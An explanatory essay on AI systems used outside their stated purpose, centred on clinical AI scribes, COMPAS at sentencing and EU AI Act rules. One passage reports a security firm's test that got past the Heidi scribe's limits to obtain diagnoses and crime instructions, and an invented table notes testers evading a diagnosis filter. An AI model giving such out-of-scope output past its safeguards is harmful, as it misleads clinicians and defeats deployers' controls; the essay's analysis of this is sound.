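# Unintended use of AI systems and the limits of understanding their components

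## What purpose, use and component mean

Unintended use of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is any use outside its intended purpose. The intended purpose is the use that the provider states for the system, including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market. Unintended use can be innocent, as when an office buys a chatbot to answer customers' questions and lets its staff draft contracts with it, or malicious, as when a fraudster uses the chatbot to write scam letters. AI systems are harder to judge than most tools because many of their components, the separately made parts of a deployed system, get their behaviour from training on data rather than from written rules. Nobody, including the provider, can tell from inspecting such a component everything it will do.

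### A hospital buys a note-taker

In an invented example, a hospital buys an AI assistant for its clinics. The assistant records a consultation, transcribes it and condenses the transcript into a clinical note, which it files in the patient's record once the doctor has approved it. The provider sells the assistant only for this purpose. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. After some weeks, a few clinicians notice that the box in which they ask for a shorter note, or for a letter to the family doctor, accepts any request. One of them asks what might explain the patient's symptoms and gets a ranked list of diagnoses that looks good. By spring, clinicians in two departments are using the assistant this way.

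The invented example resembles real products, known as AI scribes or ambient scribes, which clinics have adopted largely to save time. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users saved more than half an hour of work a day. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, counted twenty-seven scribes in use in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) and reported that regulators treated none of them as a medical device. That is hard to reconcile with *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, a report from Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, which lists one scribe, TORTUS, as a device that its maker has declared to be in the lowest risk class. On either account, no outside body had to certify these products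 as medical devices before clinics began to use them.

The free-text box is realistic too. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* lists what a scribe may do (transcribe, summarise, fill in templates, attach clinical codes, draft letters, write to the health record). It warns that users who can type their own instructions may get output beyond the product's purpose without intending to. NHS England asks suppliers to set up guardrails, including against requests for a diagnosis.

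### Use, behaviour and failure

Unintended use begins when someone decides, even carelessly, to use a system for a job its provider did not offer. Clinicians do this when they ask the assistant for diagnoses.

Unintended behaviour can occur without such a decision. Suppose that a doctor in the same hospital asks only for a note, and the draft lists "possible early Parkinson's disease" under the assessment heading, though neither doctor nor patient had raised it. The suggestion may be medically sound, but nobody asked for it, and a tired doctor may sign it. newsGP, the news site of the Australian general practitioners' college, quotes a report by the country's regulator in which users say that scribes frequently propose diagnoses or treatments beyond those stated. These are users' reports and give no rate. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), from the British regulator MHRA,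 likewise notes that a product built on generative AI may act outside its purpose "with or without explicit user prompting".

The difference between taking notes and making a diagnosis can be slight. In the MHRA's worked examples, a scribe does administrative work if it finds the clinical code for a condition someone named aloud, but one that analyses the conversation and test results and proposes a condition is making a diagnosis. Both products could run on the same language model.

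An AI system can also fail at its intended task. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* recounts a case from Healthwatch England, a patients' advocacy body, in which a scan showed "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a nerve condition linked to multiple sclerosis, but the AI scribe recorded demyelination. The best comparative evidence comes from a study in JAMA Network Open, described in TechTarget's *AI scribe note quality under question as adoption grows*. Researchers gave eleven scribes and human clinicians the same audio recordings of standardised primary care visits. Raters who did not know the source of each note scored the notes for accuracy, completeness, organisation and usefulness. The scribes' notes scored lower, and the scribes were less consistent than the clinicians when the recording had background noise, speakers in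 face masks or non-native speakers of English.

Ontario's Auditor General found that AI scribes approved by the province's procurement agency had produced notes with invented and missing information, according to Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes*. Officials there respond that doctors must review every note and that nobody has reported harm to a patient, though about 5,000 physicians use the tools. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because when a doctor misses an error and signs the note, nobody reports it.

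Some cases could count as either failure or unintended behaviour. Digital Trends mentions AI scribes that added psychiatric drugs nobody had mentioned to the chart. The MHRA counts invented information among the ways a product strays outside its purpose, but a hospital auditor would more likely call it a mistake in the note. A workable test is to compare the note with the recording. The assistant has done its own job badly if the note reports something nobody said or omits something somebody did say, and it has done a different job if it adds a judgement that nobody in the room had reached.

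The distinction matters because the two problems need different remedies and different evidence. A better microphone or speech recogniser reduces transcription errors but does not stop clinicians from asking the assistant for diagnoses, and more accurate notes may even encourage them to. A provider can show that 98 per cent of the statements in its notes match the recording, but that figure does not measure how often the first diagnosis on a list is right. If that diagnosis is wrong, the assistant has not failed at its intended task, because the provider never claimed that it could diagnose.

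### The model and the system around it

People often call the whole assistant "the model". In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed academic papers, laws and technical standards and found that official definitions don't clearly separate "model" from "system". They propose that, for today's neural networks, a model consists of trained parameters and an architecture, which is the exact arrangement of calculations that use those parameters. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that joins these to any other components. Under these definitions, a model alone is never a system, which agrees with the EU's AI Act.

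Under those definitions the hospital's assistant divides as follows.

| Component | What it does | Where its behaviour comes from | Model or rest of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recogniser | Turns recorded sound into a transcript | Training | Model |
| Language model | Turns the transcript into a note and responds to typed requests | Training | Model |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions with every request, such as "summarise only what the speakers said" | Someone at the provider wrote it in ordinary language | Rest of the system |
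| Retrieval index | Supplies earlier letters and local templates | Stored documents, often with a trained search model | Documents: rest of the system. Search model: a model |
| Output filter | Blocks or flags certain drafts | Written rules or training | Depends on whether it has trained parameters |
| Record-system link | Files the approved note | Written code | Rest of the system |

Sun and colleagues allow in their discussion that a stored system prompt can be a core component of the system, but in their summary tables they class it as an input and therefore not as a component. The first reading is more useful for a hospital, because the prompt is a separate thing that someone wrote and someone can edit, and an edit can change every note written the next day.

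Two legal cases that Sun and colleagues discuss show why the boundary between a model and the components around it matters. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app, of producing obscene material. It placed the fault with them rather than the underlying model because the components they had added had drawn the material out. In Italy, the concern was with the model itself. The data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over personal data in the training set and let it return after its maker, OpenAI, added disclosures for users. Those changes affected the service, so any personal data that training had left in the model may well have stayed there.

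The hospital faces the Italian problem on a small scale. When it complains about the diagnoses, the provider can add a line to the system prompt or a filter that blocks lists of diseases. Either may work well enough, but neither changes the language model, which can still produce diagnoses, and a clinician who words the request differently may still get one. The provider probably cannot alter the model much, because it has likely bought access to a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks and which other firms build into many other systems.

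### How a learned component differs from written code

A few lines of code in the record-system link add the note to the record only if a doctor has pressed "approve". A programmer can point to those lines and to the requirement behind them, and a tester can check what happens when the button is pressed and when it isn't. Programs have bugs, sometimes very obscure ones, but a bug is a departure from something that somebody wanted and could have written down.

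The speech recogniser came about differently. Its architecture is a long series of multiplications, additions and other simple operations, and the numbers by which it multiplies are its weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters. At the start the weights are random and the output is nonsense. Training supplies recordings for which people have already typed the correct transcript. For each recording a formula scores how far the output lies from that transcript, and the average score over all *n* examples is the training error:

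L(w) = (1/n) Σ ℓ( f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ )

Here *w* stands for all the weights, *xᵢ* for a recording, *yᵢ* for its correct transcript, *f* for the calculation the architecture specifies and *ℓ* for the score. Calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the error. The training program moves every weight a little in that direction, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times. A language model is first trained the same way, with the next piece of a text as the correct answer, and then goes through further rounds of training that reward helpful replies.

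The developers specify the examples, the score and the architecture. They can also require that the finished recogniser get no more than a certain percentage of words wrong. But no single weight has a requirement it can be checked against, and different sets of weights can meet the same overall requirement.

Suppose a toy model has two inputs, *a* and *b*, and two weights, and outputs w₁a + w₂b. In every training example, *a* and *b* are equal and the right answer is three times their value. The weights 3 and 0 then give zero error, as do 1 and 2, and −7 and 10. The three models behave identically on the training examples and on any test set where *a* and *b* are equal. But when *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, they output 3, 1 and −7, so fitting the training examples does not determine what a model does when *a* and *b* differ.

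Large models usually behave much more sensibly than this toy on unfamiliar inputs, but people find that out by trying them. The assistant's language model learned to continue text by training on a vast body of it, much of it presumably medical, and in the process became able to suggest causes for symptoms. No one had to specify a diagnosis function, and there is no labelled block of weights for an engineer to delete, though researchers do search inside such networks for features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to properties of the input or output.

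The weights usually stay fixed after release. If the assistant's notes change noticeably between March and April, a more likely cause is a new prompt, a new filter, different documents in the index, or the provider's switch to a newer model.

### Burrell's three kinds of opacity

Jenna Burrell's *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a machine-learning system reaches its results. The first is that companies or states keep the workings secret, to protect a trade advantage or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is lack of technical skill, since reading code takes specialist training. The third is the scale and form of learned models themselves. Burrell's example is a small network that recognises handwritten digits. It does not break the task into steps that a person would name, such as finding a horizontal bar or a closed loop,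 so its workings are hard to follow even when fully visible.

Disclosure can fix ignorance caused by secrecy. If the provider gives the hospital the system prompt, the filter rules, the name of the language model and its test results, the hospital can learn a lot in an afternoon. It may find that the prompt contains no instruction about diagnoses. If the hospital lacks the skill to understand this material, it also has to train or hire someone who can. Disclosure does not fix the opacity of the learned model. A hospital with all the model's weights would have a file of billions of numbers and still not know what the assistant will write about the next patient with a tremor. The file is useful to specialists, who can do more with white-box access, which lets them inspect weights and internal activity, than with black-box access, which only lets them send inputs and look at outputs.

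One response is to judge a system by its outputs without studying its components. Participants in the MHRA's workshop leaned this way. Because language models are black boxes, they wanted regulators to consider the risk that a product's outputs pose to patients, and not solely its mechanism. This works for common events, since reviewers can count the errors in a thousand notes without examining the model's weights. It works less well for rare ones. If reviewers find no unrequested diagnosis in a thousand randomly chosen notes, the true rate could still be as high as about three in a thousand, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a hospital that writes 200,000 notes a year would file about 600 containing an unrequested diagnosis. The calculation also assumes that next year's consultations will resemble the sample, an assumption that fails when people find a new use for the system.

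Anyone judging the assistant therefore needs to know whether evidence covers the use in question and what the components could do that nobody has seen. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* makes a similar distinction when it tells NHS organisations to consider their chosen product's capabilities as well as its certification. Answering one question does not answer the other. The hospital could commission a careful trial and find the assistant's diagnoses for chest pain reliable, but the trial would not show what the language model produces when a consultation switches to Polish halfway through. Conversely, an engineer can read every line of the record-system link's code, but the hospital may still have no evidence that it is safe to let the link file notes overnight with no doctor there to approve them.

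## How AI systems come to be used outside their purpose

Some clinicians at the invented hospital tried using the note-taker for diagnosis, although nobody had decided that it should be used that way. The provider didn't offer this use and no manager approved it. The clinicians probably thought they were asking a quick question. In other cases, somebody chooses the new use deliberately, sometimes for good reasons. A system can end up in an untested use because people apply its output to a new decision, use it on a new population, let its use change gradually, reverse its objective, or receive it without a fixed purpose.

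### A new decision: COMPAS in the courtroom

COMPAS is software that scores how likely people are to commit further crimes, using their criminal files and an interview. Its maker, Northpointe, designed it to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose it for statewide use in 2012. Judges then saw the scores because they were attached to the reports judges read before sentencing. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled on a sentence given by a judge who had seen a COMPAS score.

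Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report on him included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending. It also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecution still cited the scores as factors in the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when ruling out probation. Loomis received consecutive terms of four and seven years, with six of the eleven years in confinement.

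Officials can easily reuse a score for a different decision because it is already in the file and looks relevant. A corrections officer wants to know who needs treatment or closer supervision, and a forecast of reoffending helps with that. A judge also has to consider what the offender deserves and whether the sentence will deter other people, and a forecast has little bearing on either. The scores also describe groups. According to the corrections department's guidance, someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at a young age and has failed on supervision before will score medium or high for violence even if they have never committed a violent offence. An officer might reasonably offer that person more help, but a judge who imposed a longer sentence because of the score would be punishing them for resembling other people.

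The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence and allowed judges to use COMPAS scores at sentencing within limits. Judges may consider a score when identifying low-risk offenders to divert from prison, assessing whether someone would be safe under supervision in the community, and setting the terms of probation or supervision. They may not use it to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it may not be the deciding factor on community supervision. They must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any report that contains the scores must carry written cautions, including that Northpointe keeps the weighting of the factors secret and that COMPAS "was not developed for use at sentencing".

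These limits are hard to apply because a judge who finds an offender too risky to supervise in the community has nearly decided on prison. The Supreme Court also relied on the trial judge's statement, which nobody can test, that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. It concluded that the scores had carried little or no weight, although the judge had cited them at sentencing. *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, an announcement by the developer, equivant, presented the ruling as affirming the use of COMPAS in sentencing. Neither the court's conditional approval of this new use nor the company's publicity added any evidence that the scores improve sentences.

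### A new population or setting

A system can also be used for its intended task, but with people its designers did not have in mind. *Bias in Computer Systems* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996) calls one result emergent bias, meaning unfairness that appears only in use, usually some time after the design is finished, because the users or the society around the system no longer match the designers' assumptions. One of the paper's examples is the program that matches new American doctors to hospital residencies. Its designers wrote the rules when few married couples applied together. More couples applied as more women entered medicine, and the program served them badly because it placed one partner first and fitted the other around that choice. The program had no learned components, and anyone could read its rules, which had suited the earlier applicants well enough.

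Selbst, boyd and colleagues describe a related mistake, the "portability trap", in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019). It is the failure to see that a system built for one social setting may mislead or do harm in another. Programmers learn to write reusable code, and machine-learning researchers describe their tools by the type of task, such as classifying or ranking, which leaves out the setting. Learned components make the trap easier to fall into because their weights reflect the people in the training data, but the code doesn't record who those people were.

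COMPAS is another example. Among the studies that the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed, one by New York's criminal justice agency found the accuracy of the reoffending scale satisfactory. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's inmates. A second Californian study, in 2010, concluded that COMPAS was reliable, although its violence scale, unlike its general reoffending scale, fell short of the conventional standard of 0.70. A score of 0.70 means that a randomly chosen reoffender has a 70 per cent chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who does not reoffend, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Wisconsin had not completed its own study when the court ruled, four years after the state adopted COMPAS. The tool compared offenders there with a national sample, and a defence expert testified that sentencing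 judges did not know which population the scores were based on.

Even a score that detects reoffenders equally well everywhere can mean something different in a new place. Let *p* be the share of people who reoffend, *s* the share of reoffenders whom the score flags as high risk, and *f* the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The share of flags that are correct is

sp / ( sp + f(1 − p) )

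Suppose *s* is 80 per cent and *f* is 20 per cent. In a county where 40 of every 100 people reoffend, the score flags 32 people correctly and 12 wrongly, so 73 per cent of its flags are correct. In a county where 10 of every 100 reoffend, it flags 8 correctly and 18 wrongly, so 31 per cent are correct. An official who moves from the first county to the second and trusts a flag as much as before will be wrong about most of the people flagged.

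The population can also change while the system stays the same. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise COVID-19 from symptoms such as cough, fever and loss of smell. As the virus mutates, those symptoms may become less common among the infected, and a hospital that does not know which symptoms the model relies on cannot anticipate the problem. Hospitals also buy models trained on other hospitals' patients, and a sepsis model from the software company Epic performed much worse in an outside test than the company had reported.

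### Gradual drift: the Heidi scribe

The use of an AI system can drift from its purpose without anyone deciding that it should. For example, a doctor asks an AI assistant for a shorter note, then for a letter to a colleague, then whether the letter leaves anything out, and eventually what else might explain the symptoms. Each request resembles the one before, the tool is already open, and the hospital has approved it. Under the EU's AI Act, a deployer who changes a system's purpose can take on the provider's duties, but when the change is gradual, it is hard to say who made it or when.

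Heidi, a scribe made by a Melbourne company, does much the same job as the hospital's assistant. Geekzone's *Heidi AI Scribe to Be Rolled Out Across New Zealand's Emergency Departments* reports that average documentation time fell from around 17 minutes per patient to just over four in a pilot at Hawke's Bay Hospital. RNZ (2025) reported that Health NZ, the national health service, had bought an initial 1,000 licences for emergency staff. The Otago Daily Times later reported that 1,250 doctors and front-line staff in emergency departments were using Heidi.

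That report concerned a test by Mindgard, an American security-testing company. Mindgard claimed to have bypassed Heidi's limits and obtained diagnoses, which a scribe is not supposed to give, and instructions for serious crimes. It also claimed that this took no advanced technical expertise and that a technically savvy clinician could plausibly repeat it. Mindgard's Jim Nightingale thought doctors might trust a scribe more than a general chatbot because their institution had approved it for healthcare, and that this could lead to "scope creep without awareness of crossing the line".

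Heidi's head of security, Seb Welsh, told the Otago Daily Times that nothing had happened to any user and called Mindgard's post "an overclaim". He said a user would have had to manipulate the scribe deliberately and then choose to act on its answers, and that the same is possible with any general-purpose AI. He said Heidi had found the problem and prepared fixes before Mindgard got in touch. Health NZ's Sonny Taite called it a minor issue confined to an isolated test session, with no patient information at risk, no effect on users and no connection to Health NZ's systems. He thought the test showed the safeguards working as they should.

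Heidi and Health NZ were mostly answering a question about security, and their replies to it are reasonable. The test is weaker evidence of drift than the headlines suggest. Deliberately defeating a tool's limits is almost the opposite of drifting, and Mindgard did not report that any New Zealand doctor had asked Heidi for a diagnosis. Nightingale's scope creep is a prediction, though a believable one. But in comparing Heidi with general-purpose AI, Welsh concedes that Heidi, like the hospital's assistant, stays within its purpose only as long as the components around the language model keep working.

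The evidence of drift is firmer on the providers' side. Information Age's *AI medical scribes could face Australian regulatory hurdle* describes the Australian medical products regulator's review of the twelve most widely used scribes, including Heidi. Eight had functions that probably make them medical devices, two were unlikely to be devices, and the regulator needed more information about the other two. It noted that many of the products had started as transcription and administration tools, and that some suppliers may never have considered that medical device rules could apply to them.

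Heidi has been adding functions openly. According to Computer Weekly's *Aussie AI health-tech Heidi aims to cure clinical burnout*, the company has launched a research tool for use at the point of care, and its co-founder wants doctors to be able to tell the software to check a dosage and enter the medicine in the prescribing system for them to confirm. *Heidi raises US$340M to expand AI agents in healthcare* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports new funding for a move from documentation into supervised tasks. A doctor who looks up a treatment in the research tool is using it as intended, but might not notice that asking the note-taking tool which treatment to choose falls outside that tool's purpose.

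Many doctors could now make that mistake. Information Age's *Patients deserve right to refuse AI scribes, watchdog warns* cites research in which the share of Australian doctors using scribes rose from 22 per cent in August 2024 to 40 per cent by late 2025. These figures do not measure what doctors ask the scribes to do.

### A reversed objective

A model that ranks things from good to bad can also be used to find the bad ones. Suppose a clinic buys software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments, so that staff can phone them beforehand. If the clinic came under pressure, it could use the same predictions to stop offering those patients appointments. *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina et al., 2022) reports that people could use software meant to find safe medicines to find toxic substances instead.

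When someone reverses a system's objective, the worry is that it will work very well, because the accuracy the developers achieved for the original purpose also serves the opposite one. This differs from using a system on a new population, where the usual worry is that it will stop working. A statement of intended purpose might stop a clinic manager, who has a regulator and a reputation to think about, but it won't stop someone who means harm. For the most dangerous uses, the provider therefore has to rely on controlling who gets access to the system and what they can do with it.

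### Tools whose users choose the purpose

A company that sells a general-purpose chatbot does not define its purpose very precisely, and learns what people do with it mostly by observing them. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues studied this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025) by having a language model sort a large sample of messages from OpenAI's consumer plans by topic, so that no person had to read them. By the middle of 2025, about 700 million people were using ChatGPT each week and sending some 2.5 billion messages a day. Nearly 80 per cent of conversations were requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, while only about 4 per cent were about programming. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53 to 73 per cent in a year.

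About 6 per cent of the messages were about health, fitness, beauty or self-care, which at that volume would be around 150 million a day. The category does not separate requests for a stretching routine from questions about whether a lump is cancer. People were using ChatGPT for health questions well before January 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, a version for such questions that the company said was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. At the launch, OpenAI said that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health or wellness.

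The definition of unintended use doesn't help much with a tool as open as ChatGPT. Asking it about a rash is not obviously outside its intended purpose, because the provider never drew a boundary there. Yet nobody can test a tool on everything that hundreds of millions of people might ask. The hospital's assistant has a milder form of this problem. Its provider has stated a narrow purpose, but clinicians use it through a text box much like ChatGPT's, and many of them probably learned from ChatGPT what to type there.

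### What incident records show

It is hard to say how much harm unintended use causes. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent collection, combined three public databases and found 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026 in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Language models sorted the incidents by type of risk, and the main model agreed closely with a human coder on a sample of 100. The models placed 3,828 incidents, or 43 per cent, in the domain of malicious actors and misuse, which covers disinformation, surveillance, cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and manipulation.

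The share of harm that comes from unintended use could be above or below that 43 per cent. Allmendinger and colleagues label each incident by the type of risk, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and which organisations provided or deployed the system, but not by whether the use was intended. If a government buys a surveillance system and uses it for surveillance, the incident may fall in this domain although the system did what its provider sold it to do. A doctor who acts on a scribe's wrong diagnosis has no malicious intent, so that case would more likely come under false information or under overreliance and unsafe use. For 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents, there was no named provider or deployer, and without a provider there is no stated purpose to compare the use with.

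The databases also depend on press coverage. Allmendinger and colleagues warn that the databases miss unreported incidents and overrepresent those involving large, English-speaking organisations and the kinds of harm journalists report. Journalists readily cover a faked video of a politician, but they may never hear about a missed diagnosis, because the patient doesn't know that software was involved and the doctor may not know that the software was wrong.

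Uneven press coverage can distort the proportions of malicious and innocent harm in a database built from the news. Suppose AI systems cause 1,000 malicious harms and 9,000 innocent ones in a year, and the press reports half of the malicious harms but only one in twenty of the innocent ones. The database would contain 500 malicious incidents and 450 innocent ones. Its readers would conclude that malice caused just over half of the harm, when the true share was a tenth. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

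The companies' own disclosures add little information. Allmendinger and colleagues were able to compare 1,901 of the incidents with filings that the companies involved had made to the American securities regulator, and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of these incidents. Incident databases also leave out unintended uses that went well, because only events that involve harm count as incidents. The databases give useful examples of how things go wrong, but they can't show how often unintended use leads to harm.

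### The case for repurposing

Many unintended uses go well. Doctors often prescribe approved medicines off-label, for a condition or a group of patients that the approval does not cover. Children's doctors would struggle without the practice, because manufacturers have tested many medicines only on adults. But Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford, in *Off-label Prescribing Among Office-Based Physicians* (2006), estimated that 21 per cent of American prescriptions for common drugs were off-label, and that nearly three quarters of these had little or no scientific support. Off-label prescribing therefore includes both some of the best-founded treatments in children's medicine and a great deal of guesswork, and patients cannot tell from the label alone which they are getting.

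Scientists repurpose AI systems too. The AI company DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 to predict the shapes of single protein chains. Soon after its release in 2021, biologists found that it could often predict how two chains fit together, which its training had not covered. They could check its predictions against pairs whose combined structure was already known from laboratory work. DeepMind then trained a version specifically for groups of chains. Since a wrong prediction only meant some lost time and perhaps a failed experiment for the biologists, a rule against using systems outside their stated purpose would have prevented a useful discovery without protecting anyone.

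The biologists did not know why AlphaFold could do this, but people can have good reason to depend on something they don't understand. Ratti and Zuchowski take up an argument by the philosopher Alex John London that doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have established that they do. They propose that people who build machine-learning systems should adopt a similar process for showing that a system is reliable. On this view, the opacity of the hospital's language model is not in itself a reason to forbid diagnoses. However, the clinicians have no equivalent of a trial to show that the model's diagnoses are reliable.

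The comparison with drugs has limits. Ratti and Zuchowski note that image classifiers sometimes rely on shortcuts, such as a non-medical mark that coincides with a disease in the training images, and that people usually discover this only when the classifier starts to make mistakes. A good trial in one hospital may therefore be weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in another, where the mark is missing. Also, a drug's molecule stays the same, but as Allmendinger and colleagues point out, a provider can change an AI system without telling the deployer. The new version may not perform as the tested one did.

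Even so, the argument is right to blame a lack of evidence rather than the newness of a use. AlphaFold's new use was well supported, while Wisconsin's corrections department used COMPAS for the purpose Northpointe had designed it for, but without a study of how well it worked on people in Wisconsin. The assistant at the invented hospital may turn out to be good at diagnosis, since it has the whole conversation to work from and doesn't get tired. But nobody there has yet counted how often the first diagnosis on its list is right, how often the list leaves out a serious disease, or how often a doctor changes a correct opinion after reading it.

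## Stating the purpose and deciding which uses it covers

The hospital has to decide which use of the assistant it is evaluating before it can measure how often the diagnoses are right. "Diagnosis" could mean a ranked list that a consultant checks briefly after forming an opinion, or a single answer that a junior doctor acts on during a night shift. The same error rate might be tolerable in the first case and dangerous in the second. A purpose statement records these details. The provider writes one for its product, and a careful deployer writes its own for what its staff will do, then compares the two.

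### Writing the statement

The writer can start with the task, described in terms that someone could check. A tester can find out whether the assistant "transcribes the consultation and condenses it into a draft note", but not whether it "supports clinicians". The statement then names the users and their training, and the people affected, who are often different from the users and here include the patient and any relative whose voice is in the recording. It also describes where and under what conditions the system runs, and its inputs, such as speech in a given language or letters from the patient's record.

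Writers easily forget to state how the output may influence a decision. The MHRA's report on its AI Airlock workshop treats this as part of a medical product's intended purpose, along with function, users and clinical context. This influence matters because a transcript that a doctor reads and corrects carries much less risk than the same transcript would if it triggered a prescription. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) proposes a checklist with similar fields and adds the assumptions the system depends on, such as particular sensors or human oversight. The assistant, for example, depends on a doctor having time to read the draft.

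Next, the writer should list the excluded uses that people are likely to try, since nobody can list them all. Finally, the writer gives the evidence for each claim or admits that there is none. A claim without evidence needs a test, and the use should be listed as excluded until somebody runs one.

A weak statement of the assistant's purpose might be: "The assistant uses advanced AI to help healthcare professionals work efficiently and deliver better care. It does not replace professional judgement." This purpose covers a clinician's request for a diagnosis, since the clinician is a healthcare professional trying to work efficiently. The disclaimer makes the clinician responsible for the result but does not exclude any use.

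A strong version might look like this, with invented details and figures.

| Field | Statement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Transcribes one consultation and drafts a note; on request, shortens the note or turns it into a letter to the family doctor | Reviewers compared 600 notes and 200 letters with the recordings |
| Users | Doctors and nurses who have completed the hospital's training | All the clinicians in the tests had completed it |
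| People affected | Adult outpatients and anyone who accompanies them | The test patients were adults; results for those over 80 are listed separately |
| Setting | Booked appointments in a closed room | The tests took place in such rooms |
| Inputs | Speech in English, through the supplied microphone | Error rates for each of six accents |
| Influence on decisions | A clinician who was present corrects the draft before approving it. Later readers may rely on the note as a record of what people said | Researchers planted errors in drafts and counted how many the clinicians caught |
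| Excluded uses | Suggesting diagnoses, tests or treatments; children; emergency care; consultations through an interpreter; filing without approval | Nobody has tested these uses. A filter blocks requests for a diagnosis, but testers got past it in 14 of 200 attempts |

The statement excludes consultations through an interpreter because nobody has tested the system on them. The system may well work for them, and if testing shows that it does, the provider can add them to the stated purpose.

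The hospital decides whether the statement covers a new use by comparing that use with each row. Writing a shorter note for an adult outpatient matches every row. Asking "What might explain these symptoms?" does not match the stated task, and a list of causes would influence decisions in a way the statement does not allow. The evidence on speech recognition still applies, so a trial of diagnosis could use that evidence.

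It is harder to say whether the stated purpose covers the question "Have I left anything out?" The assistant is doing its stated job if it compares the draft with the recording and finds that the draft omits a penicillin allergy the patient mentioned. But if it points out that nobody asked about family history, it is judging how well the doctor conducted the consultation, and no one has tested how well it does that. The hospital could allow a narrower version of the question, such as "List anything said in the recording that is missing from the note."

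### What the AI Act does with a stated purpose

Under the EU's AI Act, a provider's duties depend heavily on the purpose it states. The European Commission's text of *Article 3* defines the intended purpose by what the provider specifies in the instructions for use, in promotional or sales materials and statements, and in the technical documentation. A brochure that shows a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis therefore helps define the purpose, even if the manual excludes diagnosis. The same article defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a provider can easily foresee that clinicians will type medical questions into an open text box.

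Most of the relevant duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if its purpose is among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III to the Act, such as screening job applicants. It is also high-risk if it meets both conditions for regulated products in *Chapter III*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the text. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical device law, or a safety component of such a product, and that product must require assessment by an outside body.

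Under the European Commission's text of *Article 9*, providers of high-risk systems must analyse the risks of intended use and evaluate the risks of both intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. However, the clause requiring them to take measures refers only to risks identified under intended use. On its own, that clause would let a provider evaluate a misuse and do nothing about it. A later paragraph calls for reducing all the risks identified and evaluated in these steps, and under *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should also mitigate risks in the light of foreseeable misuse. Recitals are not binding in the way articles are, but the text as a whole makes better sense if providers must also address foreseeable misuse.

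The rules on testing are narrower. Providers must test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose, using metrics and thresholds suited to that purpose. No clause expressly requires them to measure its performance under foreseeable misuse. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 13*, the instructions for use must state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, and any known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks. A hospital with a high-risk scribe could therefore expect an accuracy figure for notes and a warning about using it for diagnosis.

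Under the European Commission's text of *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to ensure that they follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority for it, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

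The invented assistant is probably not high-risk as sold, because its provider offers it for an administrative job. If so, Articles 9, 13 and 26 do not apply to it, and the hospital has no duty under Article 26 to follow the manual. The clinicians' requests for diagnoses make those articles apply only if the requests change the assistant's purpose under the law.

### When a deployer becomes a provider

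Under the European Commission's text of *Article 25*, a deployer that makes a system high-risk by changing its intended purpose takes on the provider's duties. These include risk management, testing, technical documentation and a conformity assessment, which formally demonstrates that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Using the hospital's assistant for diagnosis would very probably make it high-risk. EU medical device law generally places software that informs diagnostic decisions in class IIa or above, which requires assessment by an independent certifier. Having a doctor review every list would not change the assistant's classification. Addleshaw Goddard, a law firm, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect classification because it does not change what the system is for. This part of the guidelines concerns Annex III, but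 the reasoning seems to apply to diagnosis as well.

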